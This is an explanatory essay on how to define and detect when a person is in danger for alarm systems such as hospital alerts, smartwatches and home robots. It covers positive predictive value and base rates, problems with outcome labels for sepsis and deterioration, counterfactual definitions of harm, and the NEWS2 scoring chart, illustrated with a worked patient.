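# Specifying when a person is in danger, for autonomous systems that must intervene

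## The problem and the arithmetic of alarms

Some machines have to act when a person is in danger. Hospital alert systems page a nurse when a patient's vital signs worsen, implanted defibrillators shock a heart in a lethal rhythm, and some smartwatches call an ambulance after a hard fall. Designers are now building similar behaviour into home robots and chatbots. In each case, people have to specify beforehand what counts as danger, what signs indicate it, how strong the evidence must be before the machine acts, and what the machine should do. This is hard, mostly because real emergencies are rare and many ordinary events look just like them.

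Suppose two men are each alone in a room with a camera. One collapses, dropping to the floor in about a second, and then stops moving. The other sits quietly in an armchair with his eyes closed while, over the course of the day, his urine infection turns into sepsis. CDC's *About Sepsis* defines sepsis as the body's extreme response to an infection. Without fast treatment, it can damage his tissues, shut down his organs and kill him. Both men need help, but the camera records far more evidence of this for the man who collapsed.

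A sudden emergency often has effects that a detector built for something else can pick up. The case report *Wearable saving lives* describes a patient whose cardiac arrest nobody witnessed. The patient's smartwatch had no algorithm for detecting cardiac arrest, but its fall detector registered the collapse and the watch alerted emergency services. CPR began early, and the patient survived with a good neurological outcome.

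A man with sepsis in an armchair can look much like someone having a nap. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that looks after older adults and starts a 60-second safety check when it detects closed eyes or a lying posture. Dozing in a chair therefore triggers a check, which the user ends by saying "okay" or pressing a button. The robot then ignores the closed eyes until they open again. This is a sensible way to spare a sleeper repeated questions, but it also means that a septic man who mumbles "okay" turns off the one cue that might have saved him.

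Human observers do not do much better. In *Discriminating between sick and healthy faces based on early sickness cues*, Tognetti, Thunell and colleagues (2023) showed 683 people composite photographs of volunteers, some taken two hours after an injection that causes inflammation and some after a placebo. The viewers correctly identified 60.3% of the faces as sick or healthy, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The signs of sickness were visible but weak, even though the lighting was uniform, the volunteers wore no make-up and half the faces were sick.

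Even people who can touch and question a patient often miss sepsis. *Recognition and Awareness of Sepsis by First-Aid Providers in Adults* (Kule, Stassen and colleagues, 2024), a review for an international resuscitation committee, found no sign, or set of signs, that clearly marks the condition. In one Swedish study it covers, ambulance staff spotted 36% of the patients whom the hospital later diagnosed with sepsis. *Be-SNAP*, Belgium's national sepsis plan, cites a Dutch study of 263 intensive-care patients, of whom 48.3% had consulted their family doctor in the days before admission. The doctor did not suspect an infection in 43% of those consultations. The man in the armchair is a plausible case. HSSIB's *Sepsis* (2025), a report by England's health safety investigator, concerns a nursing-home resident with a urine infection who developed sepsis in an incident that ran from 4 to 10 April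 2024. HSSIB's *Investigation reports highlight ongoing challenges in early diagnosis of sepsis* (2025) called recognition of the condition an "urgent and persistent safety risk".

Sepsis usually leaves more time to intervene than cardiac arrest does. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) reports that the chance of surviving cardiac arrest falls by 7–10% with every minute that passes without resuscitation. Sepsis is a slow-onset emergency, a threat to life that builds over minutes to days with no single dramatic sign. For *The sepsis journey and where digital alerts can help*, Lazzarino, Borek and colleagues (2025) interviewed survivors and relatives in England, who described declines lasting from a few hours to more than a week. Most had put the symptoms down to tiredness or a cold. One survivor's fitness tracker had flagged a high heart rate all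 week, and the wearer had responded by taking deep breaths. The tracker was measuring something useful while there were still days left to act, but nobody had specified what a week of high readings should lead to.

### What a designer has to settle

Suppose a company wants its home system to help the man in the armchair. Its designers have to decide whether danger means sepsis as a hospital would diagnose it or any illness that needs a doctor tonight. They also have to decide what to measure, such as posture with a camera or pulse with a wristband. Then they need a trigger, the condition that makes the system raise an alarm or act. They can write one by hand, choosing the variables and cut-offs themselves, as hospitals did with early warning scores, which combine vital signs to flag patients who are getting worse. Or they can train a learned detector, a model that estimates danger from patterns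 in past cases.

Either kind of trigger usually produces a score, so the designers also have to pick a threshold above which the system responds. The response might be a spoken question, a message to his daughter or an ambulance. Somebody also has to test whether the whole system finds people in danger and saves them. These choices depend on each other, because a low threshold may be fine if it only sets off a question but intolerable if it sets off a siren.

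### The basic measures

Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that the system flags. Specificity is the share of safe cases that it does not flag, so a specificity of 99% means a false alarm in 1% of safe cases. The base rate is how common real emergencies are among the people or hours watched. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of alarms that are real emergencies.

People, including doctors, often confuse sensitivity with PPV. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example of breast cancer screening. If the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Physicians asked for that number often give the sensitivity instead.

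Two other common measures are AUROC and lead time. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency scores higher than a randomly chosen safe case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Lead time is the time between the first alarm and the event it warned of. Reporting sensitivity without lead time can make a system look better than it is. On the surgical wards in *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, alarms on single vital signs eventually sounded for all 15 serious events, but only 13 had an alarm in the 24 hours before the event began. For this reason, Gadhoumi, Beltran and colleagues (2021) argue in *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices* that evaluators should score alert systems on accuracy, timeliness and the burden of alerts.

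### Ten thousand people for a day

In a hypothetical case, a system with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity watches 10,000 people for one day, and 10 of them have an emergency.

Of the 10 people in danger, the system catches 9 and misses 1. The other 9,990 are safe, and it wrongly flags 1% of them, which is about 100 people. That makes 109 alarms, of which 9 are real. The PPV is about 8%, or one real emergency for every 12 alarms. The general formula is:

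PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The table keeps 10,000 people and a sensitivity of 90%, and changes the other two numbers.

| Emergencies per 10,000 people | Specificity | Emergencies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 99% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
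| 10 | 90% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Ten times as many emergencies would raise PPV about as much as a tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate. But only the cut reduces the number of false alarms that people have to answer. Raising specificity to 99.9% lowers that number from 100 a day to 10, while a higher base rate leaves it at 100. Sensitivity has little effect on PPV here. If the system caught all 10 emergencies instead of 9, PPV would rise from about 8% to 9%.

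As a rough rule, for half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate can be no higher than the base rate. The base rate therefore determines how high the specificity has to be. Designers can work on specificity, and they also have some control over the base rate because they can choose whom to watch. CDC notes that most people who develop sepsis have an underlying condition or a recent hospital stay, so a system that watches only such people starts with a higher base rate.

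The CDC counts at least 1.7 million adult cases of sepsis a year in the United States. Spread over roughly 260 million adults, that is about one new case per 56,000 adults per day. At 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the invented system would raise some 600 false alarms in the general population for each real case it caught. For half of its alarms to be real, it would need a specificity of about 99.998%, using signs that ambulance crews miss most of the time. The man in the armchair is the hard case mainly because his emergency is rare on any given day and looks like many harmless things.

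An alarm with a low PPV can still be useful, though. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) points out that doctors would normally reject a diagnostic test with a PPV under 50%, whereas a ward alert with a PPV of 50% only means checking two patients to find one who is deteriorating. That is worthwhile if the check is brief and the patient could die. Twelve checks per real emergency might be worthwhile too, unless alarm fatigue leads staff to ignore the alarms.

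### The same sums with real systems

Hospital wards are a comparatively easy place to run an alarm because deterioration is relatively common there. Romero-Brufau and colleagues put the rate at about 0.02 per patient-day, twenty times the rate in the invented example. Even at that rate, with a sensitivity of 99%, a drop in specificity from 99% to 96% cuts PPV from 66% to 33%.

They use the same reasoning against AUROC, which doesn't account for the base rate and includes thresholds no hospital would use. In their illustration, one score has an AUROC of 0.93 and another has 0.88. At a workable threshold, the first catches 85% of deteriorating patients but produces 16 calls a day per 100 patients, only about 11% of which are real. The second catches 70% and produces six calls a day, 30% of which are real. A hospital that chose on AUROC alone would pick the first score, and the false alarms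 might well wear out its staff.

Outside the ward, specificity also needs a defined unit. The invented system made one judgement per person per day, but a camera-based system makes them continuously. *TaFall* (2026), which describes a fall detector that uses thermal sensing, notes that a false-alarm rate of 2% can mean dozens of needless alerts a day. At one judgement a minute, or 1,440 a day, that rate produces about 29. Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, chose not to calculate specificity because continuous monitoring offers no meaningful count of "non-falls" to divide by. False alarms per day, or per year of use, are easier to interpret.

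Their study also shows how much PPV depends on how often the people being monitored fall. A ceiling camera recorded seven residents of a Japanese care facility for people with Parkinson's disease and related disorders. In 6,272 hours it detected 39 of 74 falls, a sensitivity of 52.7%. Its PPV was 45.3%, far higher than the 8% above, but these residents together fell about once every 85 hours of recording. The PPV implies 47 false alarms, or one every 133 hours. If the same camera were in the home of somebody who falls once a year, and false alarms continued at that rate, it would raise about 66 false alarms a year and have about an even chance of detecting the one fall. Its PPV would then be under 1%.

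A smartwatch that detects a stopped pulse is probably the best example of an alarm for a sudden emergency. *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 67% in simulated arrests and one mistaken emergency call per 21.67 years of wear. Counted by the day, that is a specificity of about 99.99%, but a million wearers would still generate some 46,000 mistaken calls a year. Shah and Sunshine say that it would take millions of person-years to capture hundreds of real events, which suggests very roughly 100 arrests a year among those wearers, of which the watch would detect about 67. Even if arrests were ten times as common, mistaken calls would outnumber real ones by about 70 to one. The error rate is uncertain because it is based on so few mistaken calls. The watch has to be justified by the stakes. In the Seattle area,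 20% of people survive a witnessed cardiac arrest, compared with 4% for an unwitnessed one.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from medicine

Medicine has the longest record of building alarms for people in danger and finding out how well they work. Hospitals have monitored millions of patients, and they record deaths, cardiac arrests and transfers to intensive care. They can also run randomized trials, in which chance decides which patients or wards get the alert, to test whether it saves lives.

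A home or a street differs from a hospital ward in ways that mostly make the job harder. On a ward, a nearby nurse can quickly settle a doubtful alarm by looking at the patient, but a home system may have nobody to send except an ambulance crew. Ward patients have agreed to treatment and expect monitoring, unlike visitors or passers-by. Ward instruments are also attached to the patient, who mostly keeps still. *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* tested a wrist sensor on sedated, immobile patients, and the sensor still raised three false alerts. Its investigators caution that the rate may not hold in daily life, where movement disturbs the signal more often.

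## Deciding what counts as danger

Developers must decide which past events were emergencies before they can count the ones a detector missed. To train or test a detector, they label each past case by whether it had a recorded outcome that counts as danger. Hospital researchers have mostly used labels that depend on what doctors did. Such labels are tolerable on a ward, where staff are always attending to patients, but they are a poor guide to whether someone alone at home is in danger.

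### Four definitions and their faults

One simple option is to count a person as endangered if something bad happened within a set time, such as death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. *Development of a dynamic prediction model for unplanned ICU admission and mortality*, based on admissions to 12 Danish hospitals, uses a label like this. Both events are easy to find in hospital records, but death is a very late sign, and a transfer happens only when somebody decides on it. *Protocol describing a systematic review and mixed methods consensus process*, a plan for agreeing on what a "deteriorated" ward patient is, lists influences on that decision, including the patient's advance directives, the clinician's opinion, local escalation rules and the supply of beds.

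The supply of beds strongly affects who goes to intensive care. *Hospital and regional variations in intensive care unit admission* covers patients on ventilators in 546 Japanese hospitals, 346 of which had no intensive-care beds. The share of these patients who went to intensive care ranged from 0 to 100% across hospitals, and adjusting for patient differences hardly narrowed the gap. In France, *Variability of Intensive Care Admission Decisions for the Very Elderly* found that only one in eight very old patients who potentially met the criteria for intensive care was admitted. A label based on transfers would count the other seven as safe unless they died within the window.

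Escalation rules can also make the label circular. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* counts a call to the hospital's rapid response team as a deterioration. Staff make those calls in response to early warning criteria, so the existing criteria help produce the labels for the new algorithm.

A formal diagnosis looks more objective. Many sepsis models use Sepsis-3, the 2016 definition, which requires an infection and a rise of at least two points in SOFA, a score of how badly the organs are failing. Sepsis has no single definitive test, as *Sepsis in silico* points out, so researchers reconstruct the time of onset from records. *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* dates suspicion of infection from when staff take a culture or give intravenous antibiotics, whichever comes first, provided that the other follows soon enough.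 The SOFA rise must come between 24 hours before that moment and 12 hours after it. Onset is the time of the suspicion or the SOFA rise, whichever is earlier.

Oddly, under this rule, the time at which a doctor takes a culture can change when a patient's sepsis began, or whether the patient had sepsis at all, even if nothing in the patient's body differs. If a patient's SOFA score rises at 8 p.m., and the doctor took a culture at 2 p.m. and started antibiotics at 3 p.m., the sepsis began at 2 p.m. If the doctor had taken the culture at noon, it would have begun at noon. If the doctor had taken it at 7 a.m., the SOFA rise would have come 13 hours later, outside the limit, and the patient would not have had sepsis.

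Other versions depend even more on treatment. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* studied COMPOSER, a sepsis model, in two San Diego emergency departments. It counted patients as having sepsis only if they had a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. Under that rule, the man in the armchair would not count as a sepsis case if he died at home before anyone took his blood. A model trained on such labels may also learn to recognize a doctor's suspicion rather than the disease.

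The computed onset can also come too late to be useful. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centers, who read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average they would have started 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). A model that perfectly predicted the onset six hours ahead would still prompt treatment about an hour later than these clinicians wanted it. The survey covered only eight cases, and clinicians reading a written case may well suspect sepsis sooner than a tired doctor with 20 other patients, but the interval is still far from zero.

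Some researchers define danger by the treatment a patient went on to receive. *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* counts a transfer only if, within 12 hours, the child died, was intubated, or received drugs to support the circulation or new breathing support through a mask or similar device. This rule excludes transfers made purely as a precaution, but the study drops those children from the data altogether, including any whom the early move saved from needing a ventilator. A record of treatment also shows what patients received, which may not be what they needed. Need seems to be the better criterion, and *A Reflection on Current Definitions of Critical Care and Critical Illness* found it in six of eight published definitions of critical illness. But whether a patient needed a treatment depends on what would have happened without it, which no record contains.

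Designers of a camera or robot might prefer to define danger by visible hazards, such as a burning pan or a child on a window ledge. No doctor would have to supply the label, and the system could act before anyone got hurt. But a hazard is only a possible source of harm. A cook with a sharp knife is close to a hazard and in almost no danger, while a camera would show no hazard near the septic man.

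### When treatment erases the label

When treatment prevents a bad outcome, the record no longer shows that the patient was in danger. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of low blood pressure in the next six hours in ward patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the pressure never falls, and the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. If a model correctly flagged 100 such patients and treatment prevented the drop in pressure in 60 of them, its positive predictive value would appear to be 40%, even though every alarm was right. If developers then retrained the model on those records, it would learn that the 60 patients had been safe.

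Keeping only the untreated patients does not solve the problem, as Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) explain in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. Clinicians tend to treat patients the model rates as high-risk, so untreated patients disproportionately have low predicted risk, and the cases that matter most are missing.

Developers can state which risk they mean. In *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues (2022) used records of 22,251 Dutch Covid-19 inpatients to estimate the 28-day risk for a 75-year-old man with two other medical conditions. Their estimate depended on how they handled intensive care.

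| Question | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Will he die or go to intensive care? | 46% |
| Will he die, given the care that hospitals currently provide? | 40% |
| Would he die if he could never go to intensive care? | 39% |
| Will he die on the ward, before any move to intensive care? | 33% |

The "death or intensive care" method also rated patients under 70 as more endangered than the other methods did, because doctors often sent them to intensive care, where most of them survived. Anyone deciding whom to treat needs to answer the third question, what the risk is without the treatment. Of the 33 published Covid-19 models that Prosepe and colleagues reviewed, 21 were recommended for treatment decisions without an analysis suited to that purpose.

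The 39% is almost certainly too low, since taking away intensive care should raise a patient's risk above 40%. Prosepe and colleagues blame missing data on factors, such as oxygen levels, that affect both who goes to intensive care and who dies. The most relevant of the four numbers is therefore the hardest to estimate.

### Danger as a comparison

These problems suggest defining danger by what would happen with and without help. A person is in danger if serious harm is likely without intervention and intervention would make it less likely. This definition is counterfactual because at least one of the two cases never happens. In medicine, *The burden of critical illness among adults in a Swedish region* defines critical illness in a similar way, as failing vital organs with some potential for recovery and a high risk of imminent death if nobody provides care. But the study had to use cut-offs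 for vital signs to find such patients.

In symbols, a person is in danger if both of these hold:

P(harm | wait) ≥ r

P(harm | wait) − P(harm | help) ≥ b

Here r is the lowest risk worth responding to, and b is the smallest worthwhile benefit. "Likely" shouldn't mean more likely than not. If a man has a 5% chance of dying by morning and a doctor could cut it to 1%, most people would want the doctor.

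The second condition is necessary because a person's risk doesn't always match how much intervention would help them. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* followed 34,087 patients with potential sepsis. About 40% had only "possible" sepsis. Very few of these patients developed it, and antibiotic timing made little difference to their outcomes.

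Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, supply a formula for the harm that an action does. It compares how well off a person is with how well off that person would have been under some default action:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y<sub>ā</sub> = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The action taken is a, the circumstances are x, the actual outcome is y and the default action is ā. U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The sum runs over every outcome y* that could have followed from the default action. It gives the average amount by which those outcomes would have been better than the actual one, weighted by probability, with worse outcomes counted as zero.

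The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is 80% with either treatment, but their harm differs. The first treatment's harm is zero because the patients who die would also have died without it. The second's is 0.1 because half of the patients it kills, or 10% of all patients, would have survived untreated.

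To apply this to an alarm, a designer has to treat silence as an action and choose a default action to compare it with. Richens and colleagues consider a bystander who has no duty of care and lets a patient die. The default is to do nothing, which is what the bystander did, so the harm is zero. For a doctor whose guidelines require treatment, the default is to treat, so not treating is harmful. A home alarm is more like the doctor, because people install it to call for help. With calling as the default, the expected harm of silence is the probability that the man dies without a call but would have lived with one. If help never makes anyone worse off, this equals the drop in risk in the second condition above.

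Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of wellbeing, d, instead of a default action. In their account, an event x harms a person who ends up with outcome o if:

- u(o) < d, meaning that the outcome is worse than the default level;
- x rather than some alternative x′ caused o rather than a better outcome o′, so that u(o) < u(o′).

The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something worse. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. Its driver, Bob, would officially need ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. If the only other option was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but not strictly, since the collision would have been worse. Bob replies that he could have swerved safely if the car had alerted him. If the model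 includes that option and he is right about his driving, the harm is strict. An alarm designer faces the same issue, because the benefit of intervening depends on which interventions are considered.

Researchers disagree about whether such comparisons are coherent. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) give a hypothetical example with three options for tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. Yet no treatment leaves at least two-thirds better off than weak antibiotics, so choosing by pairwise harm leads in a circle. They prefer to compare average utility, which cannot produce circles and can be measured in randomized trials. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply that counterfactual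 preferences are coherent if they range over everything that could have happened under each option. They say circles can appear when people reduce these preferences to comparisons of actual outcomes that depend on which options are available. An alarm designer can mostly avoid the dispute, because the two conditions above use average risks, and measuring every response against the same baseline, waiting, gives each response a single number by which to rank it.

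### A patient beyond help, and a rescuer who got there first

A man with a torn artery that no surgeon could repair will die whether or not an ambulance comes. The drop in risk is zero, so he is not "in danger" by the counterfactual definition. Richens and colleagues' formula likewise implies that the machine's silence does him no harm. This is defensible as a rule for when a machine should try to save a life, though it sounds absurd as a description of a dying man. In practice, the machine also can't know that he is beyond help. If surgery had even a 10% chance of working, the drop in risk would be ten percentage points. He would also count as in danger if the specification included severe pain as a harm, because somebody could relieve it.

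Past records are a bad guide to who is beyond help. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients, just below a hospital's 10% cut-off for an artificial lung. The hospital refuses them the machine, they die, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for such patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can cause this kind of harm and still distinguish survivors from non-survivors well.

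Beckers and colleagues' account can count a failure to act as harm even when nobody could have saved the person. Richens and colleagues give a counterexample in which a soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays put and the soldier dies, as he would have either way. But the account lets one hold fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired. A rescue would then have worked, so the officer's inaction counts as harm. This is the wrong result for a machine deciding whether to act, because the first sniper would have fired if the officer had attempted a rescue.

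Holding facts fixed is useful for a different purpose when somebody else averts the harm. Suppose a man collapses and his wife immediately calls an ambulance and starts CPR. "Without intervention" could mean without the machine's intervention or without anyone's. On the first reading, the machine doesn't need to call because a second call would add little, but on the second, the man is in mortal danger.

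Richens and colleagues describe a case with the same ambiguity, in which Alice robs Bob moments before Eve would have. Bob would have lost his property anyway, so the total harm is zero. The researchers therefore also define a path-specific harm, which leaves out the effect of Alice's action on Eve, and by that measure Alice did harm Bob.

Designers probably need both readings. A trigger should use the first, because it has to determine whether the machine's help would add anything. A label should use the second, so that a patient whom nurses rescued still counts as an emergency. In principle, this fixes the erased labels, although somebody still has to estimate what would have happened without the nurses. The trigger also needs evidence that a rescuer is acting, because if two devices are each designed to rely on the other to call for help, neither will call when a man falls.

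### Strange behavior and accepted risks

A system that learns a person's routine can detect that a situation x is unusual, meaning that P(x) is low. Danger depends instead on P(harm | x), which may be tiny even when x is very unusual. A man who sleeps on his kitchen floor during a heatwave is probably fine, even if he has never done it before. A septic man is in danger even if he is dozing in his usual chair at his usual time. Unusual behavior can be a reason to look more closely, but it is not part of either of the two conditions.

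People also accept some risks knowingly. A climber is more likely to be seriously injured than someone on a sofa, and keeping her at home would reduce that risk, so by the bare definition she might be in danger throughout the climb. A hospice patient is very likely to die soon, and aggressive treatment might delay his death a little, but he has chosen not to have it.

Hospital researchers handle the second case by excluding patients. The study of clinical pages left out those in hospice or palliative care because their treatment plans differ. *Administrative Data Is Insufficient to Identify Near-Future Critical Illness*, which uses Canadian records, counts only "non-palliative" deaths. Excluding whole groups is convenient for research but too blunt for a device in somebody's home, because a hospice patient who is choking, or whose bed is on fire, presumably wants help.

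Beckers and colleagues' default level is a neater way to draw the line. They suggest that people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain are really disagreeing about the right default. If the default for a hospice patient is a comfortable death, a peaceful death does not fall below it, but choking does. Similarly, the climber accepted the risk of falling, but she did not agree to be left at the bottom with a broken leg while her phone did nothing.

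The person must accept the risk themselves, state which risk they accept, and be able to withdraw that acceptance. A doctor's decision doesn't count as acceptance. As far as the study shows, most of the French patients who never reached intensive care had not refused it. Physicians decided whom to admit partly on the basis of dementia and loss of function, and labeling those patients as having accepted the risk would confuse being unable to get care with refusing it.

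### A specification for a man who lives alone

In this example, the man in the armchair is 78. He wears a wristband, has agreed to monitoring, and has a daughter nearby with a key. Because sepsis can take hours or days to develop, a 48-hour window is a compromise. It gives more warning than the usual 24 hours without counting as danger every cold that might become serious next week.

The last moment at which an alarm is useful has to allow for travel. Suppose it takes three hours to get the person to a doctor and give the first antibiotics. If the clinicians in Weissman and colleagues' survey were right to want antibiotics given seven hours before Sepsis-3 onset, the alarm must sound about ten hours before that onset. In cardiac arrest, there are only minutes to respond. The remaining choices are illustrative, and the values of r and b depend on what the system does when it responds.

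| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Death, lasting organ damage, permanent loss of the ability to live alone, or severe pain that somebody could relieve |
| Time window | The outcome would occur, or become unavoidable, within 48 hours if the system stayed silent |
| Benefit | A call, a visit or an ambulance would lower the risk of that outcome by at least b |
| Exclusions | Treatments he has refused in writing, for the events he named; everyday risks he has chosen, such as climbing a ladder, until he is hurt; events where another person has confirmed that help is coming |
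| Not grounds for exclusion | His age or diagnosis; a mumbled "okay"; a relative's guess about what he would want; the fact that he often sleeps in the chair |
| Last useful moment, sepsis | About ten hours before Sepsis-3 onset |
| Last useful moment, cardiac arrest | Within the first minute if possible |
| Label for testing | Two doctors review every alarm, hospital visit and death, and judge whether he would have suffered the outcome if nobody had helped |

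## Writing the trigger by hand

The specification for the man in the armchair describes an outcome up to 48 hours away, which no sensor can observe, so his system needs a trigger based on things it can measure now. The simplest is a limit on a single measurement, such as calling for help if his breathing rate reaches 25 a minute. Implanted defibrillators start from a limit on heart rate. Many hospitals have used lists of limits called Medical Emergency Team (MET) criteria, under which one or two extreme values are enough to call a team. The alternative is a score, in which each abnormal measurement adds points and the total determines the response.

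A single limit needs only one working sensor and no arithmetic, but it can miss a person who is dangerously ill while moderately abnormal on every measure and extreme on none. The UK's National Early Warning Score (NEWS) deals with this by adding up the small abnormalities. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), which introduced the current version, states that a patient can reach 12 points, far past the level for an emergency response, without one extreme value. It also cites an analysis of almost 104,000 admissions that compared NEWS with 44 sets of medical emergency team (MET) criteria. NEWS distinguished well between patients who deteriorated and those who did not, while the MET criteria produced high alarm rates.

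### How NEWS2 works

Staff take six measurements, give each up to three points, and add two more if the patient is on oxygen. The limits below come from the official chart, the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017). Systolic pressure is the higher of the two blood pressure numbers. Staff score oxygen saturation, which a clip on the finger can measure, on Scale 1 for most people and on Scale 2 for patients whose blood retains too much carbon dioxide, usually because of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

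| Measurement | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | ≤8 | | 9–11 | 12–20 | | 21–24 | ≥25 |
| Oxygen saturation, Scale 1 (%) | ≤91 | 92–93 | 94–95 | ≥96 | | | |
| Oxygen saturation, Scale 2 (%) | ≤83 | 84–85 | 86–87 | 88–92, or ≥93 on air | 93–94 on oxygen | 95–96 on oxygen | ≥97 on oxygen |
| Air or oxygen | | Oxygen | | Air | | | |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | ≤90 | 91–100 | 101–110 | 111–219 | | | ≥220 |
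| Pulse per minute | ≤40 | | 41–50 | 51–90 | 91–110 | 111–130 | ≥131 |
| Consciousness | | | | Alert | | | Newly confused, responds only to voice or pain, or unresponsive |
| Temperature (°C) | ≤35 | | 35.1–36 | 36.1–38 | 38.1–39 | ≥39.1 | |

The total determines how often staff repeat the measurements and who comes to see the patient. The tiers below combine *NEWS thresholds and triggers* with *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds*, both published by the Royal College of Physicians in 2017.

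| Score | Risk | Minimum monitoring | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring continues |
| 1–4 | Low | Every 4–6 hours | A nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 on any one measurement | Low to medium | Hourly | The patient's medical team, usually a ward doctor, reviews the patient urgently |
| 5–6 | Medium | Hourly | A clinician or team trained in acute illness assesses the patient urgently |
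| 7 or more | High | Continuous | A team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment |

The row for a 3 on any one measurement adds a limit on single measurements to the points score. It covers patients such as a man who is newly confused but otherwise normal, whose total score is only 3. The first version of NEWS required the same response to one extreme value as to a total of 5. An analysis of a large set of patient records later found that escalating care on one extreme value would increase the workload by 40% but the detection of bad outcomes by only 3%. The College kept the rule in 2017 but lowered the level of response.

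### A worked patient

Suppose a nurse visits the man in the armchair and takes his measurements. The table shows their scores on NEWS2 and on qSOFA, a much shorter score introduced with the Sepsis-3 definition in 2016. qSOFA gives one point each for a breathing rate of 22 or more, a systolic pressure of 100 or less, and an altered mental state. Two points indicate a high risk.

| Measurement | Value | NEWS2 points | qSOFA points |
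|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| Oxygen saturation (Scale 1) | 94% | 1 | |
| Air or oxygen | Air | 0 | |
| Systolic pressure | 105 | 1 | 0 |
| Pulse | 105 | 1 | |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.2 °C | 1 | |
| Total | | 6 | 1 |

The official chart puts a total of 6 in the medium tier. On a ward, someone trained in acute illness would see him urgently. Because he has an infection, they would also have to consider sepsis, as the College advises at any score of 5 or more. qSOFA would not flag him. Neither would a list of limits set at NEWS2's extremes, since none of his values scores 3.

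A small counting error could change his total, though. Nurses often count breaths for 30 seconds and double the result, so 11 breaths give a rate of 22 and 10 breaths give a rate of 20. If the nurse missed one breath, he would lose both of his breathing points, because NEWS2 gives no points at 20 and two at 21. His total would then be 4, and only a ward nurse would have to assess him. A wristband could easily count only three of his six points, if it measured just pulse, saturation and temperature and its software treated the missing values as normal.

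### Where the cut-offs came from

The College's working group based the cut-offs on data, existing practice and opinion. It picked measurements that hospitals already took, then reviewed the weights in older scores and adjusted them, partly on its members' clinical judgment. To set the threshold of five, it looked at how often alerts would occur at each total and how well NEWS predicted deaths in hospital.

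Members of the group tested NEWS against 33 older scores, using 198,755 sets of measurements from 35,585 admissions to one UK hospital. NEWS was the best at identifying patients who, within 24 hours, would have a cardiac arrest, go to intensive care unexpectedly or die, and it did so with the fewest alarms. The test was not fully independent, because the group had developed the score partly from the same database.

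Later evidence from elsewhere supports the general ranking. Among 2,003 patients with sepsis in Scottish emergency departments, 5.5% of those with a first score of 0–4 died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% of those with 5–6 and 27.6% of those with 9 or more. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* (Sebat, Sebat and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 8 million published observations, in which 0.06% of patients scoring below five died within 24 hours, compared with 1.78% of those scoring five or more. The risk was about thirty times higher in that higher-scoring group, but more than 98% of them survived the 24 hours.

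None of this shows that danger begins at a breathing rate of 21 rather than 20 or 23. The workload at a threshold of five is also uncertain. In its report, the College estimates that about 5% of patients in an admissions unit will reach that threshold, but also that about 20% of all measurement sets in a typical large hospital will.

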